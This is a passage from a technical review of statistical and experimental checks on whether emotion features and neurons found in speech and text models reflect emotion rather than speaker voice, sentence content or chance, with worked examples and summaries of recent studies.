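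Long clips can also give good features low scores. A feature that fires on 5% of neutral tokens and 20% of angry ones will almost certainly fire at least once in any clip of 100 tokens, so its score is about 0.006 even though it fires four times as often in angry speech. Researchers can avoid this by also measuring the share of tokens on which a feature fires, or by using the same number of tokens from both clips in a pair. In Du and colleagues' comparison, features selected by token counts were worse for steering, so token counts are better as an additional check than as a replacement for the clip-based score.

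The score also compares each emotion only with neutral speech. Du and colleagues found no overlap between the top six features for anger, happiness and sadness, which they take as evidence that the model represents these emotions separately. But a feature could fire on every angry clip and 90% of happy ones, and still rank in the top six only for anger. Showing that a feature is specific to anger also requires comparing anger with the other emotions.

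### Ranking neurons

Research on neurons in audio-language models usually compares all the emotions at once. Zhao and colleagues start from each neuron's firing rate P(e), the share of an emotion's tokens on which the neuron is active. Longer clips do not in themselves raise this share, but they contribute more tokens to it, so a slow speaker influences it more than a fast one.

Four methods, called selectors, turn these rates into a ranking:

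- LAP uses the firing rate P(e) itself, and prefers neurons that fire often during the emotion.
- LAPE divides the neuron's rates by their sum, which gives shares p(e) that add up to 1, and calculates the entropy −Σ p(e) log p(e). The entropy is low if most of the firing occurs in one emotion, so the lowest values rank first.
- MAD is the absolute difference between P(e) and the neuron's average rate over all emotions. It also selects neurons that are unusually quiet during the emotion.
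- The contrastive selector, ConAct, subtracts the second-highest rate from the highest. The neuron receives this margin as its score for the emotion with the highest rate, and 0 for the others.

The four neurons below are invented, and show what each method rewards. The last four columns give their scores for anger.

| Neuron | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Neutral | LAP | LAPE | MAD | ConAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
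| Always active | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Anger | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Energetic speech | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.11 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Almost never active | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

LAP ranks the neuron that is always active first. LAPE gives the top rank to the neuron that almost never fires, because its few activations all happened to occur during anger. MAD and ConAct both rank the anger neuron first. MAD ranks the neuron for energetic speech close behind it, but ConAct scores that neuron near zero because it fires nearly as often for happiness as for anger.

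Zhao and colleagues' experiment of switching off the selected neurons, described earlier, gave similar results. Switching off the neurons chosen by MAD and ConAct mainly reduced accuracy on the emotion they were chosen for. ConAct was more specific in two models, and MAD was slightly more specific in the third. With LAP, the loss of accuracy on the chosen emotion differed from the average loss on the others by less than one point, and with LAPE by less than five. In one model, Audio Flamingo 3, switching off LAP's neurons lowered accuracy by about 35 points on every emotion, as one would expect if the model always needs those neurons.

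In the study of speech-generating models, the contrastive selector (there called CAS) was again the most specific on Qwen2.5-Omni, which takes speech as input and also produces it. Steering with its neurons raised the share of outputs with the intended emotion by nearly four percentage points more than steering with neurons for other emotions, compared with about two for MAD. But steering with the CAS neurons also changed more of the words. On one of the other two models, the differences were too small to separate the methods, and on the other, the two emotion recognisers gave different estimates of the contrastive selector's advantage.

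None of the four methods accounts for who is speaking or what they say. The audio-language study selected its neurons using collections in which the words fit the emotion, and kept only clips that the model had already classified correctly, which likely include many whose words make the emotion obvious. Zhao and colleagues tested the neurons on held-out utterances but did not hold out speakers. IEMOCAP has only ten actors, so the same voices almost certainly appeared in both the selection and test clips. Their results changed little after a modest number of clips, which shows that random error was small. But adding clips does not reduce a confound, so a stable ranking can still be wrong.

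### Lucky features

If none of the 4,096 features in Du and colleagues' dictionary had anything to do with anger, and a researcher tested each one for a difference between angry and neutral speech, about 205 would still pass by chance at the usual 5% significance level (4,096 × 0.05). Ranking the features can hide this problem, because a ranking always has a top six, even if every feature in it is noise. Similarly, selecting the top 0.5% of neurons will always produce some "emotion neurons".

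With more clips, a feature is less likely to get a high score by chance. Suppose 4,096 unrelated features each fire in half of all clips, whatever the emotion. With 100 pairs, the highest paired score among them would be about 0.25. With 10,852 pairs, the number that Du and colleagues had for each emotion, it would be only about 0.02, so chance does not explain their best features. But with so many pairs, trivial differences can be statistically significant, such as a score of 0.03 due to slightly longer clips. A researcher with this much data should also require a minimum score.

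The simplest correction for running many tests is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. This makes even one false hit unlikely, but it can miss weak but genuine features. A less strict method controls the proportion of false hits among the features that pass. If 300 features pass at a level of 0.003, chance would account for about 12 of them (4,096 × 0.003), or 4%, which many researchers would accept. Neither correction removes a confound. The feature for the actor's voice in the opening example would pass both, because its activation does differ between the angry and the neutral clips.

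### Shuffling the labels

Shuffling the emotion labels can account for both chance and imbalance between speakers or sentences. The researcher groups the clips into cells, each with one speaker and one sentence, and shuffles the labels at random within each cell. The researcher repeats this many times and checks how often the shuffled labels produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Every shuffle leaves each speaker and sentence with the same number of angry labels as before, so a difference that comes only from the speaker or the sentence also appears with the shuffled labels.

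In the unbalanced set of invented clips from the previous section, speaker 1 had three angry clips and one neutral one. Two of the four cells contained both an angry and a neutral clip, and the other two contained only one emotion, so there are four ways to arrange the labels. Feature C, which followed the voice, has a difference of 2 in all four. The real labels do no better than shuffled ones, so the researcher can discard the feature. For Feature A, the genuine anger feature, the four arrangements give 2, 1, 1 and 0. The real labels give the largest difference, but with only four arrangements, this would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

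In the balanced set, all four cells have one clip of each emotion, which allows 16 arrangements. Feature A's real difference is the largest of the 16, so its probability under chance is 1/16, or about 6%. Feature B, which responded to anger in one sentence, reaches its real difference in four of the 16, or 25%. Its probability is this high only because there are so few clips. With ten speakers instead of two, Feature B would match its real difference in only one arrangement out of 1,024. Shuffling within cells removes features like C, but not features like B.

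Real collections have too many possible label arrangements to list, so researchers draw a sample. They can also correct for many tests in the same step. For each shuffle, they apply the same new labels to all 4,096 features and record the highest score that any feature reaches. After 1,000 shuffles, they keep only features whose real score exceeds 95% of these maxima. Taking the maximum over the whole dictionary accounts for the number of features and for any that tend to fire together.

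Labels should be shuffled in units that match the claim. In ESD, ten speakers each recorded 350 sentences in both an angry and a neutral voice, which gives 3,500 pairs. A feature that responds to only one speaker's anger has 350 supporting pairs, so it would easily pass a test that shuffles each pair separately. If the claim is about speakers in general, the researcher should swap all of a speaker's labels together. Ten speakers then allow only 1,024 arrangements, so no feature can reach a p-value below about 0.001, well above the 0.000012 required by the strict correction for 4,096 tests. CREMA-D has 91 speakers, which is enough to avoid this limit.

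The method controls for less in natural speech. Nearly every sentence in MSP-Podcast is unique, so a cell with one speaker and one sentence usually contains a single clip, which leaves nothing to shuffle. Shuffling labels among all of a speaker's clips controls for the voice but leaves the words as a possible explanation. Recording conditions are another possible confound. If one episode is angry and another is neutral, a feature for the sound of one recording session can look like an emotion feature. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* avoided a similar problem by keeping all the utterances from an episode in the same half of the data.

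### Choosing on one part and testing on another

Features at the top of a ranking are there partly by luck, so their scores tend to fall on a second measurement. In the example with 100 pairs, the highest-scoring unrelated feature reached 0.25 by chance and would score about 0 on new clips. A researcher should therefore choose features on one part of the data and report their scores on another. This also reduces the number of tests, because only the shortlisted features need testing on the second part. For six features, the strict correction requires a probability below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, instead of 0.000012.

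Testing on new clips removes the effect of luck, but it exposes a confound only if the clips also come from new voices or contain new sentences. In their study of speech-generating models, Zhao and colleagues split ESD's English recordings by speaker and sentence. They chose neurons using the first 200 sentences from six speakers. They then tested those neurons on the last 100 sentences from eight speakers, including the original six, and on all 350 sentences from two held-out speakers. The held-out speakers also read the 200 sentences used to choose the neurons, so only their last 100 sentences, or 200 clips per emotion, are new in both voice and words.

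## Testing for sentence content

Researchers can check whether a feature that keeps its score on new clips is responding to the words. The easiest checks reuse the recordings that produced the score, while those that take more work need new speech or new text.

### Matched pairs

In a matched pair, like those used to compute the paired selectivity score, both recordings have the same words and voice, so a feature that responds only to the words activates equally in both. If a feature separates angry from neutral conversation but shows no difference across many matched pairs, the researcher should stop calling it a feature for an angry voice.

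Passing the test is weaker evidence, because comparing two recordings with identical words cannot show whether a feature also responds to words. The invented example below has four features and two sentences, "The train leaves at nine" and "Get out of my house", each spoken in a flat voice and in an angry one.

| What activates the feature | Train sentence, flat | Train sentence, angry | House sentence, flat | House sentence, angry |
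|---|---|---|---|---|
| An angry voice | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Angry words | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Either one, half each | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Only both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In conversation, the words usually fit the mood, so a researcher would in effect compare the last column with the first and find a difference of 4 for all four features. Matched pairs give differences of 4, 0, 2 and 0 with the train sentence, and 4, 0, 2 and 4 with the house sentence. The word feature fails both times, as it should. The feature that responds to either cue passes both times, although angry words in a flat voice activate it as strongly as an angry voice does. The feature that needs both cues passes only with the house sentence.

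The six anger features that Du and colleagues selected scored 1 on such pairs, so the spoken words alone cannot explain them. But the sentences were unemotional, like the train sentence, so these results don't show whether those features would also activate on angry words in a calm voice.

### Words in the prompt

Two recordings with the same spoken words can still come from different text inputs. Some text-to-speech systems accept a written instruction, such as a request for an angry tone, along with the words to be spoken. If a researcher creates the angry recording in each pair this way, the model has processed the word "angry" for that recording but not for the other.

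*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* reports a feature that would look like an anger feature under this design. The paper studies CosyVoice3, whose language model receives both the instruction and the text to be spoken as text tokens, then generates speech tokens. The feature, found in the SAE for layer 20, fires on the letters "ang", in "angry" and "anger" but also in "hanging". In pairs made with the instruction "speak in an angry tone", it would fire on every angry clip, but on a neutral clip only if the sentence itself contained those letters.

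The experimenters classified each feature in the SAE's dictionary by the 20 tokens in the dataset that activated it most strongly. They called a feature speech-linked if at least 80% of those tokens (16 of 20) were speech tokens, text-linked if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise.

The shares of speech-linked, text-linked and mixed features change a lot from layer to layer. At layer 0, 45.1% of the features were speech-linked, 12.3% were text-linked and the rest were mixed. By layer 20, 74.3% were speech-linked and 4.1% were mixed. At layer 23, the last one, 83.1% were text-linked, so a search for emotion features there would mostly turn up text-linked features. Part of this shift may come from the data, because the sequences at layer 23 were much shorter than at the earlier layers and consisted mostly of text positions.

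Another text-linked feature at layer 20 fires on the word "British" in written descriptions of the speaker's accent. It would look like a feature for the accent itself if a researcher compared speech generated from such descriptions with other speech.

A text-linked result is strong evidence that a feature does not track the voice, but a speech-linked result is only weak evidence that it does, partly because speech tokens outnumber text tokens. Ten seconds of speech has 250 speech tokens but perhaps 40 text tokens. If a feature's strongest activations fell at random on such clips, about 17 of its top 20 would be on speech tokens, enough to count as speech-linked.

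Speech tokens also carry words. The speech-linked features at layer 20 include one for the sound /k/ and one for the spoken ending "-ing", both of which track sentence content. The experimenters had to rely on labels written by Gemini to tell such features from features for tone, and the labels were less reliable for speech. When Gemini rated how well other examples fitted a label, a true example outranked a false one 92% of the time for text-linked features and 65% of the time for speech-linked ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

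Researchers can avoid prompt words by setting the emotion with a reference recording, as Du and colleagues did. If the system accepts only written instructions, they can vary the wording. A feature that fires for "in an angry tone" but not for "as if someone had just cheated you" is responding to the word "angry".

### Sentences that played no part in the selection

Testing on held-out sentences identifies features like the hypothetical Feature B, which responded to anger in only one sentence and would score nearly zero on any others.

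The split has to be by sentence, because each English sentence in ESD appears in 50 clips. If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the clips for testing, practically every sentence in them will also appear in the clips used for selection.

The CosyVoice3 experimenters also trained classifiers to detect emotion from the model's activations, but they compared emotional and neutral clips from different corpora, which could have inflated the scores. They took 500 clips for each of four emotions from ESD and 500 neutral clips from Emilia. Averaged over the emotions, an emotional clip outranked a neutral one 96.6% of the time at layer 0 and essentially always from layer 8 on. A single SAE entry reached about 93% at layers 12 and 16. The text that the model was about to speak came from the same 500 transcripts for every emotion, but the words in the clips differed between ESD and Emilia, as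 did the speakers and recording conditions, so a classifier could score well by recognising ESD. The experimenters used five-fold cross-validation with folds balanced by emotion, which does not prevent the same sentence from appearing in both training and test data. They could have made a fair comparison with ESD's own neutral recordings.

Testing on held-out sentences is less useful for natural speech, because phrases such as "get out" recur across sentences and a feature that responds to those words will fire on them again. The researcher can instead list the words on which the feature fires most strongly and test it only on clips that don't contain them.

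Checking for emotion names does not rule out sentence content, because people seldom name their emotion when they express it. Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Text All You Need?*, built a speech system that represents each slice of sound as a mixture of 16 tokens from a text model's vocabulary. Using only the chosen tokens, a classifier identified the emotion of 63.3% of recordings by speakers who were not in its training data, compared with 23.7% for always guessing the most common emotion. Hsu and colleagues concluded that the classifier was not relying on words, because emotion names appeared in only 0.08% of the token sets. But one of the eight collections of recordings in the test was IEMOCAP, where the words usually fit the emotion, so the classifier may still have relied on them.

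In a more convincing experiment, they shuffled the slices of each recording into random order before passing them to the language model. The transcriptions then had more errors than there were words, while emotion accuracy fell from 84.3% to 52.3%, still far above 23.7%. Much of the information about emotion therefore survives without the order that makes words intelligible. That information may still include fragments of words, because shuffling doesn't change what is in each slice.

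### When the words and the voice disagree

Matched pairs leave out the angry sentence in a flat voice, as the table of four invented features shows. To test this case, a researcher can have a text-to-speech system read emotional sentences neutrally and neutral sentences emotionally. A feature for an angry voice should fire only on the neutral sentences read angrily.

*Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents TWIN-SER, a benchmark made up entirely of clips whose words and voice suggest different emotions. Gemini wrote each line with a scenario that gives it a different emotion from the one its words suggest. In one, a character with a dry sense of humour casually mentions that the building is on fire, so the words suggest fear but the voice is neutral. Gemini also labelled the emotion of the words and the intended emotion of the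 voice. Another system then spoke each line in one of 21 voices, chosen at random. Twelve people listened to the clips and discarded those in which the voice did not clearly convey the intended emotion. The remaining 378 clips, 230 in Chinese and 148 in English, last about 19 minutes in total.

Peng and colleagues tested several recognisers on TWIN-SER and on ordinary collections. For HuBERT, Whisper and emotion2vec, they trained a small classifier on each model's output, using data that included parts of RAVDESS and ESD. The audio-language models Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni answered directly. Their own system, DAS, processes words and sound separately before combining them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Emo-Emilia is another collection the classifiers had not trained on, and it contains no deliberate conflicts.

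| Recogniser | RAVDESS | ESD | Emo-Emilia | TWIN-SER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 70.0 | 80.1 | 34.4 | 32.9 |
| Whisper | 62.3 | 84.5 | 50.5 | 47.3 |
| emotion2vec | 70.1 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 85.7 | 37.0 | 69.6 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 75.4 | 51.6 | 70.6 | 34.7 |
| DAS | 76.6 | 87.3 | 51.1 | 59.4 |

The two Qwen models score 36 to 37 points lower on TWIN-SER, where the words and the voice conflict, than on Emo-Emilia, where they agree. Whisper loses only about three points between the same two datasets, so the evidence that the conflict lowers scores is much stronger for the Qwen models. Peng and colleagues emphasise falls such as HuBERT's, from 80.1% on ESD to 32.9% on TWIN-SER, and attribute them to the conflict. But HuBERT does almost as badly on Emo-Emilia, so most of its fall probably comes from unfamiliar recordings.

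Even that comparison is imperfect, because TWIN-SER also differs from Emo-Emilia in its sentences and voices. A better control would be the same synthetic voices reading the same lines in a tone that fits the words. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's wrong answers matched the emotion of the words or were wrong in some other way.

Every sentence in RAVDESS and ESD occurs in every emotion, so the words can't indicate which emotion is being expressed. Peng and colleagues also suggest that both collections are biased towards the meaning of the words, because systems that process only the sound did poorly on them, but those systems probably discard some of the cues in the voice.

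These results concern whole recognisers, but a researcher can use the same clips to test a single feature. TWIN-SER has 58 clips with an angry voice and 60 with angry words, and no clip is in both groups because the voice and words always convey conflicting emotions. A feature for an angry voice should fire on the 58, and a feature for angry words on the 60. A feature for any emotion in the voice should not fire on the 61 clips that have a neutral voice and emotional words.

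False alarms on the angry words count more against a feature than misses on the angry voices. In one of the angry clips, a loser congratulates the winner with barely concealed resentment, and a feature for open, shouted anger could reasonably miss it. A feature that responds to both words and tone isn't necessarily a failure. People also combine the two when they judge a sarcastic remark, so the feature may track the emotion that a listener would perceive. But it fails if the researcher claims that it tracks only the voice.

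### Adding words to neutral text

If a researcher suspects that particular words activate a feature, the direct test is to add those words to neutral material. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, developed a systematic version of this test for text models. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on direct answers. But step-by-step reasoning also contains words such as "wait" and "but" more often, so the features might simply track those words. The test has four steps:

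1. Record each feature's highest activation in every reasoning text and every other text. Rank the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and keep the top 100.
2. For each of these, find the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts, and do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
3. Insert them into text without reasoning. Ma and colleagues put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or substituted them for random words. They also inserted the short sequences, and single tokens together with the words that usually come before them.
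4. Calculate d again, this time between the altered and the original text, and use the largest effect from any way of inserting the words.

Ma and colleagues called a feature token-driven if d was at least 0.8 and the probability of getting the result by chance was below 1%. They called features with d between 0.5 and 0.8 partially token-driven, those between 0.2 and 0.5 weakly token-driven, and the rest context-dependent. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90% of candidates failed because they responded to the inserted words.

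A context-dependent feature may still respond to a longer phrase or a style of writing, so Ma and colleagues used a language model to test these features. For each feature, the model tried to write texts that contained no reasoning but activated the feature, and to paraphrase reasoning texts so that they kept their meaning but no longer activated it. A feature counted as a genuine reasoning feature only if the model could do neither, and no feature met this standard.

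They also give a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to produce such features. Suppose that the model's activation on reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of a cue that always appears, such as the word "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. An SAE with an idealised dictionary then looks for activations z that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of their absolute values. The penalty reduces each activation by λ/2 and sets anything smaller than that to zero. With a = b = 1, k − 1 = 100 and λ = 0.5, the cue's activation shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The varying part is spread so thinly that a typical activation is about 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.25. Ma and colleagues prove a bound on how much of it survives, and for these numbers it is 1.4%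 of the squared length. The SAE keeps the cue and loses nearly everything else about the reasoning.

They prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, the kind Du and colleagues used. By the same logic, an SAE trained on angry text might keep a feature for "furious" but lose the many indirect ways of expressing anger. The calculation assumes a fixed dictionary and a cue that is always present, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

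The insertion test needs changes before it can be used for emotion. Inserting "furious" can make a text angrier, whereas inserting "wait" does not make it more logical, so a genuine anger feature in a text model might respond to the insertion. A researcher could instead use the word without its emotional meaning, as in "The word furious has seven letters", or insert words that only tend to accompany anger, such as "lawyer" or "refund". For speech, the researcher could insert the word in a flat voice.

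The effect size d can also mislead. Suppose a feature averages 10 on angry text and 0.1 on neutral text, and the inserted words raise it to 0.3. If the standard deviation is 0.2, then d is 1 and the feature counts as token-driven, even though the words produce only 2% of its response to anger. Researchers should therefore also report the increase as a share of the feature's response to angry text. Ma and colleagues compared the altered text with the original, so a feature that reacts to any interruption would also count as token-driven. Inserting the same number of ordinary words would control for that.

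### Keyword, topic or emotional meaning

In a text model, tests for sentence content check whether an emotion feature responds to a keyword such as "furious", a topic such as funerals, or the emotional meaning of the passage, which a writer can express without such a keyword or topic.

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) shortlisted emotion features with a method that does little to exclude features for keywords or topics. He gave Gemma 3 1B, a small text model from Google, eight emotional texts on subjects such as grief, rage, love and betrayal, and eight factual texts on subjects such as scheduling, cooking and the weather. At layer 22, 310 of the SAE's 16,384 features had activations above 5 on the emotional texts and below 1 on the factual ones. These include features for emotion, but a feature for family members or personal relationships could also pass, because factual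 texts about recipes and the weather don't mention them. Glover reports that a grief passage activates features for loss, absence and memory. He considers this an advantage because it gives a richer picture of the emotion, but it also means that the list mixes emotions with their usual subjects.

One of his later results suggests that many of the 310 features track something common to emotional writing. When he added the full emotion vectors back into the model, its output was identical for every emotion. The vectors had distinct effects only after he restricted each one to the 50 features that differed most from the average.

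Neither a larger dataset nor evidence that the model uses the features rules out sentence content as a confound. Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, started from 9,870 texts in which people described their own emotional experiences. They asked seven text models which emotion each text implied, and shortlisted the features with the highest average activation for each emotion. They switched off each shortlisted feature, measured how much the model's score for that emotion changed, and kept the features whose effects were concentrated on particular emotions. In one model, switching off the selected features in the final layers changed up to about 80% of the correct answers.

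This shows that the models use the features to name emotions. But a feature for funerals would also pass this test, because a funeral is a good reason to answer "sadness". In some models, the features for joy separated into social pleasures and achievements, and those for disgust into physical contamination and violations of social norms. These divisions seem to be at least partly by topic. The features still legitimately explain how the models infer emotions, but a monitor that used them could flag any discussion of a funeral as sadness.

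Anthropic used the same 100 topics for every emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories on each topic for each of 171 emotions, or 1,200 stories per emotion, about characters experiencing that emotion. The researchers ran the stories through the same model and averaged its activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To calculate each emotion's difference-in-means vector, they subtracted the average over all the emotions, rather than a neutral average, from that emotion's average.

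The stories for each emotion cover the same 100 topics in equal numbers, so the effect of topic alone cancels out. Hong (2026), who repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reports in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* that keywords are also less of a problem because the stories avoided naming the emotion.

The model chose the details of each story. Even on the same topic, its sad stories may mention hospitals more often than its happy ones, and the sadness vector would then partly represent hospitals. The researchers read ten randomly chosen stories for each of 30 emotions, or 300 of the 205,200 stories. That is enough to confirm that the stories express the right emotions, but a consistent difference in setting would be hard to notice.

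Subtracting the overall average removes from the vectors whatever all the emotions share, such as the style of a short story, but it may also remove a general signal for emotional text. The average also depends on the list of emotions. Hong classed 103 of the 171 emotions as negative and 68 as positive, so the average is probably somewhat more negative than neutral text.

### Removing the components of neutral text

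The Anthropic researchers found that things unrelated to emotion still influenced the vectors at times. To reduce this, they recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and calculated the principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They took enough of the top components to account for 50% of the variation, and removed them from every emotion vector. For components u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length 1, the calculation is

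v′ = v − (v·u₁)u₁ − (v·u₂)u₂ − …

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and neutral text varied mainly in the first, which tracks formality. Removing that first component would turn a calm vector of (3, 4) into (0, 4). This would correct a confound if the calm stories were more formal only by accident. But if the model represents calm partly through formal language, it would delete a genuine part of the vector, in this case 36% of its squared length.

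The second number stays at 4 whatever it represents. If it represents hospitals in a sadness vector, the confound remains in full, because neutral transcripts rarely vary in how much they involve hospitals. The method can only remove directions in which neutral text varies a lot, so it misses a confound that occurs mainly in the emotional stories. It also leaves in place the half of the variation in neutral text that the smaller components account for.

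The choice of neutral text therefore matters. Hong used 200 factual question-and-answer dialogues because Anthropic had not specified its set. Researchers can repeat the analysis with several sets and treat any result that depends on one of them with suspicion. Anthropic found that its main results also held with the original vectors, before any removal, so the removal is unlikely to have created them. This is not evidence that the confounds are gone, and the researchers say that some probably remain.

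### Changing only a number

Anthropic's most controlled test of the emotion vectors kept the keywords and topic nearly constant. In the prompt "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", the researchers varied X from safe to life-threatening doses and measured the vectors just before the model's reply. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The mentions of pain and medicine and the rest of the wording were the same in every version, so they cannot explain the change.

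A fear vector that didn't respond to a higher dose in the user's message would be suspect, because a person reading the message would become more alarmed. A vector that only tracked large numbers would also pass, so a researcher needs sentences in which a larger number is good news. The test covers few emotions, because it is easier to make a message more frightening than more nostalgic by changing a number. It also can't separate fear from a related response, such as recognising that the user needs urgent help.

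Hong ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B with six sentences, including the Tylenol one, and four vectors (afraid, happy, sad and calm). Activation moved in the expected direction in 19 of the 24 combinations. The relationship between number and activation was strong in 20, so at least one strong relationship ran in the wrong direction. Hong published the report himself and set his own pass marks, but the five failures still show that vectors built from 1,200 stories per emotion on matched topics can respond wrongly when only a number changes.

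## Testing for speaker identity

Matched pairs also remove features that respond only to a voice, but they may not remove features that respond to anger in some voices but not others. Natural speech has few matched pairs, so features that respond only to a voice can remain there too. Researchers can find both kinds by scoring each speaker separately instead of averaging over all clips.

### Choosing on some speakers and measuring on others

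As with sentences, the researcher chooses features using some speakers and scores them again on others. The researcher also has to set any threshold or scaling factor using only the first group, or information about the test speakers leaks into the choice.

A collection such as RAVDESS, with 24 actors, is small enough that the researcher can use every actor both to choose features and to test them. The researcher chooses features on 20 actors, tests them on the other four, and repeats this six times with a different four each time. Baah-Mensah and Owusu used a similar rotation for emotion recognisers. The rotation also shows which features were chosen because of a single actor, since they drop off the shortlist in the round that excludes that actor.

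A researcher needs two test sets to separate the effect of new voices from the usual drop on new clips: one with new clips from the speakers used to select the features, and one with clips from new speakers. Zhao and colleagues made this comparison for their emotion neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni. They doubled the neurons' activations while the model converted neutral speech into emotional speech, and measured how much more often a recogniser detected the target emotion in the output. For anger, the gain was large with both familiar and new voices. With new voices, the gain for surprise was smaller but still positive, and the gain for sadness dropped noticeably. The happiness neurons increased detection a little with familiar voices, but had no effect or slightly reduced it with new voices.

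The new voices came from only two people, and the effect could easily differ for another speaker. Two of the eight "familiar" speakers contributed no clips to the ranking, so the comparison probably understates how much the neurons depend on the speakers used to select them.

Speaker labels can be unreliable too. In the corpus that Diwan and colleagues used, roughly 143,000 of the 151,000 speaker labels come from Emilia and MSP-Podcast. Emilia numbers its speakers separately in each batch, and each MSP-Podcast clip without a known speaker received its own label. The same person can therefore have several labels, so some speakers in a held-out test may also appear in the training data.

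### Counting speakers instead of clips

The simplest way to score speakers separately is to count those in whom the feature rises with anger. For each speaker, the researcher subtracts the feature's average activation on neutral clips from its average on angry clips of the same sentences, and notes whether the difference is positive. If the feature had nothing to do with anger, each speaker's sign would be like a coin toss. The probability that at least k of n speakers have a positive difference would then be

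P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k speakers out of n.

Suppose 20 of the 24 RAVDESS actors show a higher activation for anger. There are 10,626 ways for exactly 20 actors to show this, 2,024 ways for 21, 276 for 22, 24 for 23 and one for 24. That makes 12,951 out of 16,777,216 possible outcomes, so chance alone would produce a result of at least 20 actors about 8 times in 10,000.

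SAE features often don't activate, so some speakers will have a difference of exactly zero. The usual practice is to drop these speakers, which reduces n. A feature that fires on one actor's voice regardless of emotion has a difference near zero for him and exactly zero for everyone else. A feature that fires only when he is angry has one positive difference and 23 zeros, so n is 1 and the probability is 50%.

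The number of speakers who must show a positive difference depends on how many features the researcher tests. The table shows the smallest number that is statistically significant at the 5% level, after dividing that level by the number of features.

| Collection | Speakers | One feature | Six shortlisted features | All 4,096 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAVEE | 4 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
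| ESD (English part) | 10 | 9 | 10 | Impossible |
| RAVDESS | 24 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 54 | 58 | 66 |

SAVEE, a small collection of acted English speech, has only four speakers, and even agreement among all four would occur by chance 1 time in 16, or about 6%. In RAVDESS, agreement among 20 of 24 speakers is convincing for a feature already shortlisted on other data. But in a dictionary of 4,096 unrelated features, about three would reach 20 by chance.

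A low probability does not mean that the feature works for nearly everyone. In CREMA-D, 54 positive speakers are enough to rule out chance for one feature, but they are only 59% of the speakers. A result of 20 out of 24 speakers is compatible with a feature that works for about 63% to 95% of people like those actors. The exceptions are also worth checking for a shared trait. If all four were among the 12 women in RAVDESS, the feature might respond to anger only in low voices. Four exceptions chosen at random would all be women about 5% of the time.

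### Why the clip is the wrong unit

The test should count speakers rather than clips, because clips by one person resemble each other, so each additional one adds less information than a clip by someone new. Suppose a feature has no general connection with anger, but quirks of each voice make it equally likely to rise or fall a little when that speaker is angry. With ten speakers, it will rise in at least seven of them 17% of the time. If it rises in every pair from exactly seven speakers and falls in every pair from the other three, then 2,450 of ESD's 3,500 angry-neutral pairs will have a positive difference. If the pairs were independent, the expected number would be 1,750, with a standard deviation of about 30, so a test that assumed independence would wrongly find overwhelming evidence for an anger feature.

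A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much the clips are really worth. With S speakers and m pairs from each, the number of independent pairs that would give the same precision is

n_eff = S·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation in the angry-minus-neutral difference that lies between speakers. If ρ is 0.5, ESD's 3,500 pairs are worth about 20. CREMA-D has 91 speakers with 12 sentences each, or 1,092 pairs, and these are worth 168. So CREMA-D has less than a third as many pairs but gives about eight times as much information about speakers in general. More sentences per speaker barely help in ESD, because n_eff can never exceed S/ρ.

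The sign count ignores the size of each difference, so one extreme speaker has little effect on it. But a feature with 20 tiny positive differences and four large negative ones also passes. Researchers should therefore also publish the individual differences, which for 24 speakers fit in one small chart.

### What happens to emotion recognisers

Baah-Mensah and Owusu's audit is the best evidence on how much performance depends on familiar voices. They scored seven published recognisers first on actors from the training data and then on new actors. For the first test, they split the clips at random, as many papers do. For the second, they calculated all scaling factors from the training data alone.

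The tests covered all seven recognisers on RAVDESS, EMO-DB and SAVEE, and one of them, EmoFormer, also on EARS, which has 107 speakers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with familiar actors, then with new ones. Random guessing would score 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the others.

| Recogniser | Altered copies of test clips in training | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
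| Small classifier on wav2vec2, a pretrained speech encoder | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Image transformer applied to spectrograms | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
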